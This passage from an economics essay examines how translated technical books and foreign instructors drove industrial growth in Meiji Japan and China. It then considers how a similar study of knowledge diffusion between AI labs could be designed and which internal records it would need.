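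Across 71 Japanese industries, from the early 1880s to just before 1910, each additional standard deviation of relevance was associated with export growth 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growth 1.2 points faster. The timing is also consistent with the books having helped. Between 1875 and 1880, before most of them existed, exports grew more slowly in the industries with the most to learn than in the others. The relationship turned positive around 1890 and was clearly positive by 1895. In other Asian countries, which had few technical books, export growth did not shift in favour of these industries.

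The main difficulty is that Japan also brought in foreign instructors and advisers. One government purchasing agent wanted to bring home a foreign instructor, or "live machine", with each machine purchased. The government hired 2,400 foreigners, who provided about 9,500 person-years of training and advice, and it paid for Japanese students to go abroad. By 1890, 91% of boys were enrolled in elementary school.

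Foreign hiring had peaked by about 1875, too early for it alone to explain a sudden change around 1890. But the instructors' students needed time to graduate and take charge of factories, so a delay of 15 years would not be surprising. Some of the best engineers didn't need translations, because the Imperial College of Engineering taught them in English from British manuals. The translated books may have helped mainly because Japan now had people who could use them.

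The comparison with Europe is also weaker than it first appears. Juhász and colleagues found that the effect of relevance on exports was 7.8 points a year higher in countries that spoke the four main technical languages than in other countries outside Japan. But relevance was associated with a fall of 7.0 points in those other countries, so the net effect for the four languages was only 0.8 points, compared with 12.1 for Japan. Juhász and colleagues suggest that Japan gained more because it had started later and had more to learn.

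They conclude that written knowledge was probably necessary for industrial growth but not sufficient. China, for example, had about 1,000 technical books in 1950 and over 30,000 by the early 1960s, yet its income per person was barely higher in 1961 than in 1950. They blame Mao's policies for this. The steel plants without Soviet training also began to lose their advantage even though China had by then translated many Russian textbooks, which is further evidence that books could not easily replace teachers.

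In AI, the closest equivalent to the arrival of the books is the publication of an important method, such as DeepSeek's account of reasoning training in January 2025. Researchers could first estimate how much the method should help with each skill, without looking at rivals' results. Reasoning training, for example, should help much more with contest mathematics than with remembering facts. They could then check whether rivals improved most on the skills with high estimates, and whether this pattern appeared only after publication. Public releases are too infrequent for this check, so researchers would need regular test scores from unreleased models.

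Researchers doing a similar study of AI labs would also struggle to find a comparison group. Japan got its technical books when most of Asia still had very few, but every AI lab can read a new paper the day it appears. The researchers would have to compare different skills, or compare labs that have the staff to use the paper with labs that don't.

A lab can download working code or a finished model and benefit from it without understanding why it works, whereas a Japanese mill owner who had read a manual still had to buy machines and teach workers to run them. The lab's scores could therefore rise faster after publication than Japanese exports did, even if its researchers had learned less.

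### The records that only labs hold

Much of this evidence comes from detailed records that historians could later read. China's Steel Association collected annual reports from every plant on output, materials, machines and engineers, and other files recorded when Soviet equipment and experts arrived. Statistics China declassified historical data for Giorcelli and Li, and Thompson had the shipyards' wartime records. A comparable study of AI would need records that labs treat as commercial secrets.

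| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Logs of all training runs, including failed ones | How many attempts and days a team needs to reach a known result |
| Experiment compute by project and month | Whether a slow team lacked skill or was waiting for chips |
| Data purchases and use of rivals' outputs | Improvements that an analyst might otherwise credit to experience |
| Hiring and leaving dates, with previous teams | When know-how could have entered or left a project |
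| Internal completion dates and private test scores | The true lag, without the wait before release |
| Dated versions of code and internal documents | When a method became available in writing, and to whom |

Failed runs are the most informative of these, because released models reflect only what eventually worked. Suppose two teams with equal chips try to repeat the same published result. An experienced team needs four runs and three weeks, and a new team needs 15 runs and ten weeks. If the runs had to be done one after another, inexperience delayed the new team by seven weeks. Logs of the 11 extra runs would record what went wrong. If the solutions were already in the documents, the new team had failed to read them or to see that they applied. If the experienced team had avoided the same mistakes without written instructions, its advantage was much closer to tacit skill.

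Figures for experiment compute need dates as well as totals, because a team may wait two months for chips and then use many of them in a few days.

There are too few leading labs to repeat the steel study with one observation per company. An analyst could instead compare projects within a lab, if experienced recruits joined some earlier than others, and a large lab might have dozens of projects. But software projects can copy each other's improvements faster than steel plants could. If a recruit fixes a fault in shared training code, every project benefits at once, so the comparison understates the recruit's contribution. The code's version history would show when each fix spread, so the analyst could end the comparison at that point or count the other projects as beneficiaries.

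Visa delays could make recruits' starting dates largely random. If a lab had assigned its recruits to projects before anyone knew whose visa would be late, some projects would wait months for their new colleague, much as Tangshan waited for experts whose translators were still learning Chinese.
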